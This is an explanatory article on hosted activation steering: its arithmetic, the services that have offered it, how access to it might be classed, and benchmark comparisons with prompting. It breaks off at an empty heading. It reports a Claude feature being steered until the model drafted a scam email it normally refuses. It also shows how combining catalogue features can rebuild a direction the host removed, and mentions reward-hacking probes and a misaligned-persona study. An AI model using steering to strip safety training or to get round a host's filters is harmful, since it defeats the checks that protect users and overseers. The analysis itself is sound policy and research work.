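# Hosted activation steering: what it lets users change in a model, and how access to it should be classed

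## What is hosted activation steering?

Hosted activation steering is a service that lets a user change how a language model behaves by altering the numbers the model computes as it runs. The model stays on the servers of the host, the company or research group that operates the service. The user sends a text and a description of the change, which is often as simple as turning an item labelled "talks like a pirate" up or down. The host makes the change as the model runs and returns the resulting text.

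Activation steering falls between two older ways of adapting a model, prompting and fine-tuning. In prompting, the user writes instructions or examples into the input without intervening in the model's computation. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen data, which changes its weights, the numbers that are set in training and otherwise stay the same from one request to the next. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to moving the starting point, and steering to deflecting the path taken across the land.

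### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software around the model picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how they work as follows. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score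 for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They change with the text, while the weights stay fixed. Each layer reads from and adds to a running list of these numbers, called the residual stream. Later work credits this way of describing transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream holds 1,600 numbers for each token.

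The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because whatever someone adds to it at one layer becomes part of the input to every later layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions.

### Adding a vector

The basic form of steering is one addition:

x → x + a·v

Here x is the activation, meaning the residual stream for one token at one layer. The steering vector v is a list of the same length that gives a direction, and the steering strength a is a number that sets how far to push the activation in that direction. A negative strength pushes it the opposite way. Researchers have also tried rotating or rescaling the activation, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists several such rules but uses plain addition in its own experiments.

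Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation at the last token of a request for a greeting is x = (2, −1, 0.5), and the steering vector for pirate talk is v = (1, 0, 2). At a strength of 2 the new activation is

(2, −1, 0.5) + 2 × (1, 0, 2) = (4, −1, 4.5).

Suppose also that no layers remain and that the model has only two candidates for its next word. It scores "Hello" by the first number and "Ahoy" by the third. Without steering, the scores are 2 and 0.5, and the softmax gives "Ahoy" a probability of 18%. With steering, the scores are 4 and 4.5, and the probability of "Ahoy" rises to 62%. It would have been 27% at a strength of 0.5, 97% at a strength of 5, and 8% at a strength of −1. Steering also raised the score for "Hello", though by less. Steering vectors in real models also change things other than their target, which is one reason strong steering can damage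 an answer.

In a real model, many layers usually follow the addition, so the outcome is harder to predict. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that one fixed vector can be used for many texts, but its effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. Someone steering a model therefore has to choose a layer and token positions as well as a vector and a strength.

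In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed how much a steering vector's effect can depend on the layer where it is added. They added a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at different layers in turn and counted how often the model's continuations contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The vector had an effect even at the first layer, but the effect was strongest around the sixth and weakened after that. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering.

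### Where steering vectors come from

A common way to get a steering vector is to run the model on texts that show a property and on texts that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second group's average from the first's. In the toy model, if the average activation is (1.5, 0.5, 2) on pirate texts and (0.5, 0.5, 0) on plain ones, the difference is (1, 0, 2), the vector used above.

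Turner and colleagues made a steering vector from only two texts, the words "Love" and "Hate". They ran a model on each word, subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and multiplied the result by a chosen strength. They then added this vector to the model's activations while it processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The weights were the same in both runs. Later methods average over many examples, which makes the vector less dependent on the wording of any one of them. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) subtracts the average activation on the remaining test items from the average on one group, then scales the result to a length of one. The experimenters added this vector at layer 40 at every token position and used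 a run at strength zero as the control.

The other usual source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few standard parts. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a value for each of a very large number of features, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

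x ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

The f's are the feature values for this token, the d's are the directions, and b is a constant. Training sets the d's and b by jointly minimising the gap between the rewritten activation and the real one and a penalty on the size of the feature values. The penalty drives most of the values to zero. Each direction d can then serve as a steering vector.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features had a value above zero. The sums of these features captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so a sizeable part of what the model computes may have no feature. The model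 could also name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

Features come out of training without names. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Goodfire, an interpretability company that ran a hosted steering service, describes the usual way to label them. Goodfire collected passages on which each feature was active and asked another language model, Claude, what the passages had in common. A label made this way describes the texts that activate a feature, not the effect of turning it up. Goodfire found that some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did little or nothing.

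Researchers have not settled which source gives better vectors. Templeton and colleagues compared them on seven concepts for which feature steering already worked, building each difference vector from only one or two examples per side. The difference vector did about as well as the feature on two concepts. On the other five, which included sycophancy and errors in code, only the feature gave useful results. The choice of concepts favoured features, and the researchers expected that difference vectors built from more examples might do as well or better. Ostermann and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which features did worse than difference vectors. They also describe a third way to get a vector, which is to train it directly on examples of the wanted output.

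Computing a difference vector requires access to the model's activations, which a user who sees only text does not have. An SAE gives the host a ready-made list of vectors to choose from. A service has a catalogue interface if users can pick only from the host's list, and a free-vector interface if it accepts any vector they supply.

### Setting a feature instead of adding to it

With an SAE a host can do something that plain addition does not allow, which is to hold a feature at a chosen value. Researchers call this clamping. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the part that the SAE reconstructs and the error that it leaves over. They replaced one feature's value in the first part, left the error as it was, and passed the sum on to the remaining layers. They did so at every token. If the feature's value was f and the chosen value is c, the whole operation comes to

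x → x + (c − f)·d

With clamping, the push depends on the token, because f does. For example, if the pirate feature's value is 0.5 at one token and 3 at another, adding the vector at a strength of 2 raises these to 2.5 and 5. Clamping the feature to 2 instead adds 1.5·d at the first token and subtracts 1·d at the second, so both end at 2. Clamping to zero removes only as much of the feature as the SAE detected, and so does nothing where it detected none, whereas adding a negative multiple of the vector pushes every token away from the concept, whether or not it was present. Clamping also takes more compute, since the host has to run the SAE alongside the model to get f at every step.

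Steering strength has no common unit, so a "5" on one service need not match a "5" on another. Templeton and colleagues measure strength in multiples of the highest value a feature reached on the texts used to train the SAE. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times that maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They mostly used strengths between −10 and 10. At around ±100, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token endlessly.

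Whatever scale is used for steering strength, there is a range that produces the target behaviour without badly damaging the rest of the answer. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows this for a pirate feature, using a question about the Andromeda galaxy. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. Most facts were still right at 0.6. At 1 many were wrong, and some distances were given in nautical terms. By 1.4 every factual claim was false, but the language model that graded the answers for style and coherence still gave a high score.

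### One request, step by step

Neuronpedia, a public platform for research on the insides of models, prints a complete request in its documentation page, Neuronpedia's *Steering*. The user sends the following:

- a text to continue, "The most iconic structure on Earth is";
- the name of the model, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google;
- a feature, identified by its SAE at layer 20 and its index number, 3124;
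- a strength of 38.5, and a multiplier of 4 that applies to all features in the request;
- ordinary generation settings, including a limit of 48 tokens.

The host looks up the direction stored for feature 3124 and multiplies it by 38.5 × 4, or 154. It then runs the model on the text and adds the scaled direction to the residual stream at layer 20. The later layers process the altered activations and produce probabilities for the next token. The host picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it reaches the limit. It returns two texts, one from the unsteered model and one from the steered model.

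The service never gives the user the model's weights. Anyone can download Gemma 2 elsewhere, but users could steer a closed model only on the host's servers, and only for as long as the host allowed. Goodfire withdrew its interface and its API in February 2026. Some hosts return more than text. Goodfire's *Quickstart*, for example, describes a function that reports which features were active in a conversation, though this gives the user far less than the weights would.

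The change lasts only for one request. If the next request names no features, the model runs without steering. To get the same behaviour again, a user can save the settings and send them each time. A steered variant is a model together with a saved set of settings. In Goodfire's service, the settings were a short file sent with each chat message, so one copy of the model could serve many users with different variants.

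### The ladder of access

What a user may see and change in a model is that user's access level. The common levels form a rough ladder.

| Access level | What the user can change |
|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that goes into the model |
| Sampling controls | How the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, for example how often it takes an unlikely one |
| Hosted steering | The activations at certain layers, for the length of one request |
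| Fine-tuning API | The weights of a private copy of the model, or a small add-on to them, by way of training data; the host keeps the result |
| Open weights | Everything, on the user's own machines |

A higher rung does not always include the abilities of the ones below it. Someone with open weights can do everything the lower rungs allow, but a customer of a fine-tuning API can change the weights without having direct access to activations. Steering's place on the third rung is therefore debatable.

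Hosted activation steering could be classed lower, closer to prompting, because the weights stay the same, the change ends with the request, and every change passes through the host. It could also be classed higher, closer to fine-tuning, because it acts inside the model rather than through its text input, and adding a vector at the same layer for every token has the same effect as a constant that training could have written into the weights. Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering could circumvent safety behaviour that a model learned in training, and they say that researchers do not yet understand well how the two interact. Vendors have stressed steering's power for their own reasons. Writing as Goodfire's chief executive, Ho (2024) said in *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* that steering can be "significantly more powerful" than methods that treat the model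 as a black box, in which he included both prompting and fine-tuning.

Ostermann and colleagues conclude that steering is a distinct kind of adaptation, which answers a researcher's question about mechanism. Hosts and regulators have to decide who may use steering, with what checks and on which models. They already have rules of this sort for prompts and for fine-tuning, and could treat steering like either one or give it a level of its own. The right choice may differ between a catalogue interface, where the host has chosen every direction on offer, and a free-vector interface, where the user can push the model in directions the host has never examined.

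## Which services have offered it, and what could users do?

Two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, have offered hosted steering to outside developers. Anthropic ran a restricted preview from mid-2024, and Goodfire ran a public service called Ember from December 2024 until February 2026. Researchers have also been able to steer models through Neuronpedia and through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic service that runs experiments on shared models. Ember's users chose features from a list and gave each a number, while NDIF's users can send code that rewrites activations almost anywhere in the model.

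### Anthropic's Beta Steering API

Anthropic's preview grew out of its research on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic announced that research in May 2024 and described an experiment with a feature that is active when the model reads scam emails. Claude normally refuses to write a scam email, but it drafted one when the researchers turned the feature up far enough. Anthropic added that users of its models could not "strip safeguards and manipulate models in this way". Customers could write prompts and adjust sampling controls, but they had no access to features.

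A few weeks later, Anthropic invited developers to apply for some of that access through its Beta Steering API. In the sign-up form, it offered "a subset of Claude's internal features", documentation and example code. It warned that it could not admit everyone and limited the preview to experiments, so testers could not offer a steered Claude to their own customers. It also reserved the right to monitor use and revoke access at any time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* described the offer similarly.

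The preview meant the May statement was no longer fully true, because testers could now manipulate the model from inside, at least with the subset of features they were given. Whether they could also strip its safeguards depended on which features the subset contained, and Anthropic did not list them in the form. Applicants had to agree not to use steering to bypass Claude's ethical training. That condition would have been pointless if none of the features could have had such an effect, so Anthropic probably did not rely on its selection of features alone to prevent this.

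This was a catalogue interface, since testers worked with features Anthropic had picked. The form does not give a range for the steering strength or mention reading activations, conditional steering or saved settings. Anthropic said it might change or discontinue the preview at any time, and it is unclear whether the preview still runs.

### Goodfire's Ember

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024, after a research preview on Llama 3 8B. At launch, Ember ran two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and developers could get an API key through Goodfire's website. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Anthropic's preview came about six months earlier, so the claim is true only if a restricted beta does not count, or if such an API must also let users read activations.

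A user first had to find the right features in a long catalogue, and Ember had three tools for this. Feature search took a word or phrase and returned features with a related meaning. Contrastive search took two sets of examples, such as curt replies and friendly ones, and returned features that distinguished them. Auto Steer took a short description of the wanted behaviour and chose both the features and their strengths. Goodfire built Auto Steer because users found it hard to pick the right features and strengths in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

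Contrastive search and difference vectors both start from two groups of texts, but contrastive search selects from features the host already has. All the edits in Ember's documentation act on features, so users had no documented way to add a difference vector to the model.

Users also could not choose the layer. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, gives one layer for each of the SAEs behind Ember, layer 19 in the 8B model and layer 50 in the 70B model. On an average token, about 91 features were active in the 8B model and 121 in the 70B model.

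Ember could also report activations, expressed as feature values. Given a conversation, it returned the labels of the strongest features, either for the whole text or for a single token. For a joke, the list included features for jokes and tongue twisters. Users could also export the values and train other software on them. Goodfire did this for financial sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text about a company is good or bad news. It built a decision tree, which sorts texts by a short series of yes-or-no tests, using three features it labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The tree was right 75% of the time. Goodfire published no score for another method on the same texts, so the result is hard to judge.

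Conditional steering combined reading with changing. In its simplest form, the rule is

x → x + a·d if g > t, and otherwise x → x

where g is the value of a feature that the host watches, t is a threshold, and a·d is the edit, as before. An ordinary edit applies to every answer, including those where it does no good. A conditional edit leaves the model alone until the watched feature appears.

The example in Goodfire's guide makes the model funny whenever it talks like a pirate. One rule sets two joke features to 0.5 when pirate features are strong enough. A second rule stops the answer if they rise above 0.75, and the user's program receives an error instead of text. Users who did not know which features to watch could type a description such as "pirates", and the service would choose the features and the threshold. Goodfire's main showcase for conditional steering was a defence against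 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When features typical of a jailbreak appeared, the rule turned up a feature for refusing.

A user could save all of this, including the conditions, as a steered variant. Ember accepted requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a developer could point a program written for OpenAI's models at Goodfire's server and add the saved settings. The developer could otherwise use the steered model like any other chat model.

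At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, Mark Bissell of Goodfire used Ember's chat interface to inspect a case in which a Llama model failed to keep something confidential, then steered the feature involved. AI Engineer, the conference's organiser, concludes in its written account that the demonstration showed a user finding and changing one particular failure. That is well short of the guarantees developers expect from conventional software, which Goodfire aspires to match.

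Goodfire also made a version for images, Paint With Ember, which it introduced in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*. People could use it to create and edit pictures by changing the activations of an image model.

### What Goodfire did next

Goodfire withdrew Ember's API and chat demo in February 2026 and has since turned towards companies that build models. It released a new product, Silico, at the end of April. MIT Technology Review's *This startup’s new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026) reports that Silico lets engineers look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training. Goodfire offers it on request to teams training or fine-tuning a model, according to the company's *Build AI models the way you write software*.

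Silico raises a different access question from Ember, whose edits were temporary and left the weights alone. A team training its own model can already change the weights as it likes, so Silico gives the team no new permissions, though it may help the team make better changes.

Goodfire has also continued to work on reading activations. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations, so they can flag reward hacking but do not steer the model.

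Goodfire has also steered a much larger model than the two that Ember launched with. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company's engineers trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. They could then turn features up or down while the model was writing out its reasoning. Goodfire presented this as a demonstration and announced no public service for it.

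The same work shows why adding steering to a large hosted model takes more than a few lines of code. Goodfire started from SGLang, a program for running large models quickly. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long batch, cuts long prompts into chunks and, for Kimi K2, splits the model across eight processors, so anyone saving activations must work out afterwards which numbers belong to which text. Goodfire modified SGLang to keep track of this, recorded activations for 3 billion tokens in one overnight run, and built steering on the same changes. A public steering service would need similar tracking to keep one customer's steering vector from affecting another customer's answer.

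### Neuronpedia and NDIF

Part of Ember's catalogue remained available after Ember closed. Goodfire had published its SAEs, and in November 2025 Neuronpedia began running the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* dates steering on that model to 22 November, about three months before the closure. In July 2026 Neuronpedia's *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* still let visitors browse the features at layer 50, and the site's menu included a steering tool.

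Neuronpedia's users can do several of the things that Ember's could. They can search the feature labels, and they can submit a text to get the value of one feature or a list of the strongest features, either overall or at each token. For Llama 3.3 70B, one request could include up to four texts of up to 256 tokens each. Anyone can also download the site's feature labels and other data.

It covers more models than Ember had at launch, but what users can do varies by model. In the November update, users could steer Llama 3.1 8B with features they chose from seven layers, spaced from layer 3 to layer 27. The update also listed features for the same seven layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, but did not include steering for it. Users could steer Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, from an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output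 on a given prompt.

The catalogues also differ in content. According to its *Our approach to safety*, Goodfire removed features that it associated with harmful or explicit material. Neuronpedia published features from a study of a "misaligned persona", a character in the model that behaves badly, and gave examples of steering Llama 3.1 8B with them. Such features help researchers study how models go wrong, but a commercial host has an obvious reason to leave them out.

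In Neuronpedia's documented steering requests, users choose features from the site's own list, so the site is a catalogue interface in ordinary use. It may also accept vectors from users.

NDIF gives its users far more freedom. Researchers write an experiment with NNsight, a Python library, and send it to NDIF, which runs it on an open-weight model kept loaded on shared machines and returns whatever values they asked for. David Bau of Northeastern University directs NDIF. Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* describes his research as the study of the mechanisms that emerge inside generative networks.

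A user can compute a difference vector from any texts in this way and add it to later runs without the host's help. NNsight users can also copy an activation from one run into another, or set a component's output to zero to see what the model can no longer do. Conditional steering needs no special function, because users can write the condition into their code. NDIF therefore meets the definition of a free-vector interface, though adding vectors is only a small part of what it allows.

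### Ramp's Steer

Ramp, a financial technology company, built a demo called Steer. The user types any concept, such as "Existentialism" or "Elon Musk", and chooses a low, medium or strong setting. The service makes a steering vector for that concept and opens a chat with the steered model. When Ramp's team steered towards expense management, the model brought every topic back to receipts. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes the project.

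Ramp made most of the technical choices for its users because they were hard to get right. The team first tuned the three settings on a single concept, "Ramp", using Qwen 2.5 7B, and found that they did not carry over to other concepts. A strength that nudged the model towards one concept could make it incoherent on another. Strong steering could also make the model switch to Mandarin in the middle of an answer about pizza. The team then moved to Google's larger Gemma 3 27B and tested 1,280 combinations of eight sets of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts, using a language model to grade the results. The final version steers at five layers, from 23 to 47, which users never see.

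With Steer, the host builds each vector from the user's words, rather than offering a fixed list of directions or letting users supply their own vectors. The host could refuse a concept by name, much as a host can filter a prompt, but it could not examine every possible vector in advance.

### How far apart are catalogue and free-vector interfaces?

A catalogue seems much easier to control, since the host can inspect each direction before offering it. That control is weaker than it looks if users can combine features freely. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the host had removed the direction (1, 1) from its list as harmful. A user who could still reach (1, 0) and (0, 1) would only need to add both at a strength of 1:

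1·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (1, 1).

The same holds in a real model if the directions in the catalogue span the activation space, meaning that any vector the user might want is a weighted sum of them. An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has numbers, so its catalogue can span the space even after the host removes some features. A user who knows the directions can calculate the strengths needed with standard linear algebra. Goodfire published the SAEs behind Ember, so anyone could look up the directions.

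An exact match may take many features, up to 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, one for each number in the residual stream. A host can therefore keep its catalogue from becoming a free-vector interface by limiting how many features a request may change and how strongly. Clamping also makes the match harder to calculate, because the size of the push then depends on the text. But a rough copy of a removed direction might be enough for a user. A rule that treats catalogue interfaces more lightly would have to consider these limits as well as the list of features.

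### Why the base model matters

Ember's users could have steered the same models without Goodfire. Meta had published the weights of both Llama models, and Goodfire's SAEs were also public from January 2025. Someone with suitable hardware could download the weights and SAEs and make the same edits, with no host to filter requests or close the service.

IBM's vLLM-Hook lets users inspect and steer a model's internal operations. It is an add-on for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes a hypothetical bank whose product adviser is right 99% of the time but sometimes names a rival's product. The bank's engineers would feed the errors into the tool, find the parts of the model that seem responsible and apply a correction as the model runs. IBM reports no measured results for this example. vLLM-Hook works only with open-weight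 models, because the user needs the model itself.

For an open-weight model, a hosted service mainly saves users effort, though it can save them a lot. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a 70-billion-weight model takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Ember's users also did not have to train an SAE, label its features or modify the software that runs the model. A host might reasonably worry that this convenience would attract people who could not have steered the model on their own. But if the host refuses a request, a capable user can still download the model and make the same change elsewhere.

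Anthropic's preview was different because Claude's weights are not public, so testers could not have gained the same control by downloading the model. When Anthropic discussed the misuse of steering in May 2024, it pointed out that people with a model's weights already had much simpler ways to remove its safeguards. That is a good reason not to worry much about steering on open-weight models, but it is a much weaker reason for closed models, whose users do not have those simpler ways. A steering service may be their only direct access to the activations, although some developers also sell fine-tuning.

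The strongest models also tend to be closed. IBM cites a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, in which 84 of the top 150 models were open-weight but only one of those was in the top ten. A steering service on one of the other nine would give users a more capable model and a form of access to it that they could not get elsewhere. The host would also have more control over access, because users it refused could not run the model themselves.

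Ember, Neuronpedia, NDIF and Ramp's Steer have all relied on open-weight models. It is unconfirmed whether any developer of closed models offers steering to outside users today. The table compares the hosted services with vLLM-Hook, which users run themselves. "Not stated" means the answer is not clear from the available descriptions.

| Service and base model | Choice of direction | Steering strength | Reading activations | Conditional steering | Saved variants | Status |
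|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Beta Steering API; Claude (closed) | A subset of Claude's features | Adjustable, range not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Experimental preview from mid-2024; unclear whether it still runs |
| Goodfire's Ember; Llama 3.3 70B and 3.1 8B at launch (open) | Listed features, found by search or Auto Steer | A number for each feature | Yes, as feature values | Yes, including rules that stop an answer | Yes | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
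| Neuronpedia; several open models | Listed features; users' own vectors unconfirmed | A number for each feature and an overall multiplier | Yes, as feature values | Not stated | Users can keep and resend the settings | Steering tool still listed in July 2026 |
| NDIF with NNsight; open models | Any vector, and other changes written in code | Set in the user's code | Yes | Yes, in the user's code | Users keep their code | Academic service; current list of models unconfirmed |
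| Ramp's Steer; Gemma 3 27B (open) | Any concept, from which the host builds a vector | Low, medium or strong | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Experimental demo, described in 2026 |
| IBM's vLLM-Hook; the user's own open model | Set by the user | Set by the user | Yes | Not stated | Users keep their own settings | Self-hosted software, available on GitHub |

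## How far can steering change a model's behaviour?

A user's control over a steered model depends on how many different requests the service accepts and how the model responds to them. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the number of requests. In most experiments, a good prompt changed behaviour more reliably than steering did, and strong steering damaged answers.

### How much can a user specify?

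Choosing one option out of 2ⁿ takes n bits. Picking one feature from a catalogue of 65,536 therefore takes 16 bits, and picking one of 32 strengths takes 5. The table shows the bits needed for a catalogue request, a prompt and a free vector, counted the same way. The vocabulary size and the vector length are roughly those of Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the user sends | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
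| Ten catalogue features, each at one of 32 strengths | 10 × (16 + 5) | 210 |
| A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 | 1,000 × 16.97 | about 17,000 |
| A free vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each | 8,192 × 16 | about 131,000 |

The catalogue figure is slightly too high because it counts the order of the ten features, which makes no difference. The corrected figure is about 188 bits. With either figure, the prompt offers at least 80 times as many bits of choice as the catalogue request, and the free vector offers nearly eight times as many as the prompt. A user who supplied a separate vector for each of the model's 80 layers could set more than 10 million bits.

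These numbers limit what a user can choose between, but they don't measure what the requests do, which researchers have to run the model to find out. Many different requests lead to the same behaviour. Most sequences of 1,000 random tokens are nonsense, and changing the last digit of one number in a free vector would rarely change an answer. Even 210 bits allow about 10⁶³ different requests, far more than the number of behaviours anyone could describe. A small choice can also have a large effect, since a single bit is enough to switch a strong feature on or off.

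### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that many later studies have used. They took 500 concepts at a time from the feature labels that Neuronpedia publishes for Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B. They then had the models answer ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring a concept into the answer. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

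score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method therefore cannot score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, kept the best strength and scored it on five other instructions. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept. The table gives the average scores out of 2.

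| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to activations, which Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector trained on examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Averaged over both models, SAE features scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored 50% higher than on the smaller one and features scored the same. Wu and colleagues tried choosing features by how well they detected the concept in text, but this made steering slightly worse.

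The choice of concepts affects these results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas, and that the features' poor scores partly reflect bad labels. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly objects that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train these models to follow written instructions. Users of a hosted service have the same advantage when they write a prompt, so the comparison is relevant to them even if it may seem unfair as a test of steering methods.

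### Choosing better features

Some replies to AxBench argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that the feature's direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the texts that activate the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes under steering. Features with high output scores steered much better, while features with high input scores had relatively little effect, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Labels based on activating texts are therefore a poor guide to which features will steer. The study covered only Gemma 2 models and steered with one feature at a time.

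*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the features that correlate most strongly with the wanted behaviour are not the best set for steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag, kept the best matches and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. With tags from several of the 11 forums they used, feature steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting scored higher than both.

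That is a large improvement on 0.17, but it is not directly comparable with the LoRA score, which comes from AxBench's own concepts. A topic such as baseball is probably easier to work into an answer than many of those. Prompting also did better with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen doubted that the gains came entirely from clearer labels making the grader's job easier, because feature steering had nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, the only rating that depends on the label. They also found that filtering by Arad and colleagues' output score helped only modestly, so better labels seem to account for most of the gain.

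In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B by steering a single feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15. Steering had no visible effect below a strength of 5. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower, but relevance and fluency fell abruptly. At higher strengths, it repeated the letter E. The best strength was 8.5, about half the typical size of the activations at that layer.

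The right strength also depended on the question. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. But when Louapre asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. A user who saves one strength in a steered variant will therefore get uneven results across questions.

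On 400 instructions, the steered model's average ratings were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency. The benchmark scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Many answers got a zero, so the average score was only 0.44, although the harmonic mean of the three average ratings is about 1.0. A plain instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67.

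Louapre then tried to improve the steering. Clamping the feature made the concept appear more often without hurting fluency, although Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective than addition on Gemma. Penalising repeated words and making the choice of tokens less random also helped. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once was barely better than steering one, possibly because the features were redundant. This is a reason not to read much into the bit count, since adding features to a request raises the count but may not increase the effect.

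### Newer methods

Steering methods have improved considerably since AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes A-PSR, a method that learns both a steering direction and how strongly to apply it at each token, at every layer. On the sets of concepts from layer 20 of both Gemma models, A-PSR scored higher than prompting because its answers included more of the concept. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

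Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured such side effects separately in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). They tested 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. They recorded how clearly each answer expressed the concept, and measured changes in fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and responses to harmful requests. They also tested each adjustable method at a range of strengths, because testing at only one can miss side effects that appear at another.

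No activation steering method expressed the concept more clearly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. A-PSR, for example, raised the concept rating on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, but lowered scores on the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Methods that trained their intervention usually had a better trade-off between the two than those that computed it from averages or took it from a sparse autoencoder. When Yang and colleagues switched the prompts from English to other languages, the answers often still expressed the concept, but they became less relevant and less fluent.

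The best steering results come from methods that most users of hosted services have not had. A-PSR, for example, needs a separately trained direction and a changing strength at every layer, whereas Ember's users could set features from a list. A simple free-vector interface that adds one fixed vector could not reproduce A-PSR exactly, but NDIF's users could write code for something like it.

### Which behaviours respond?

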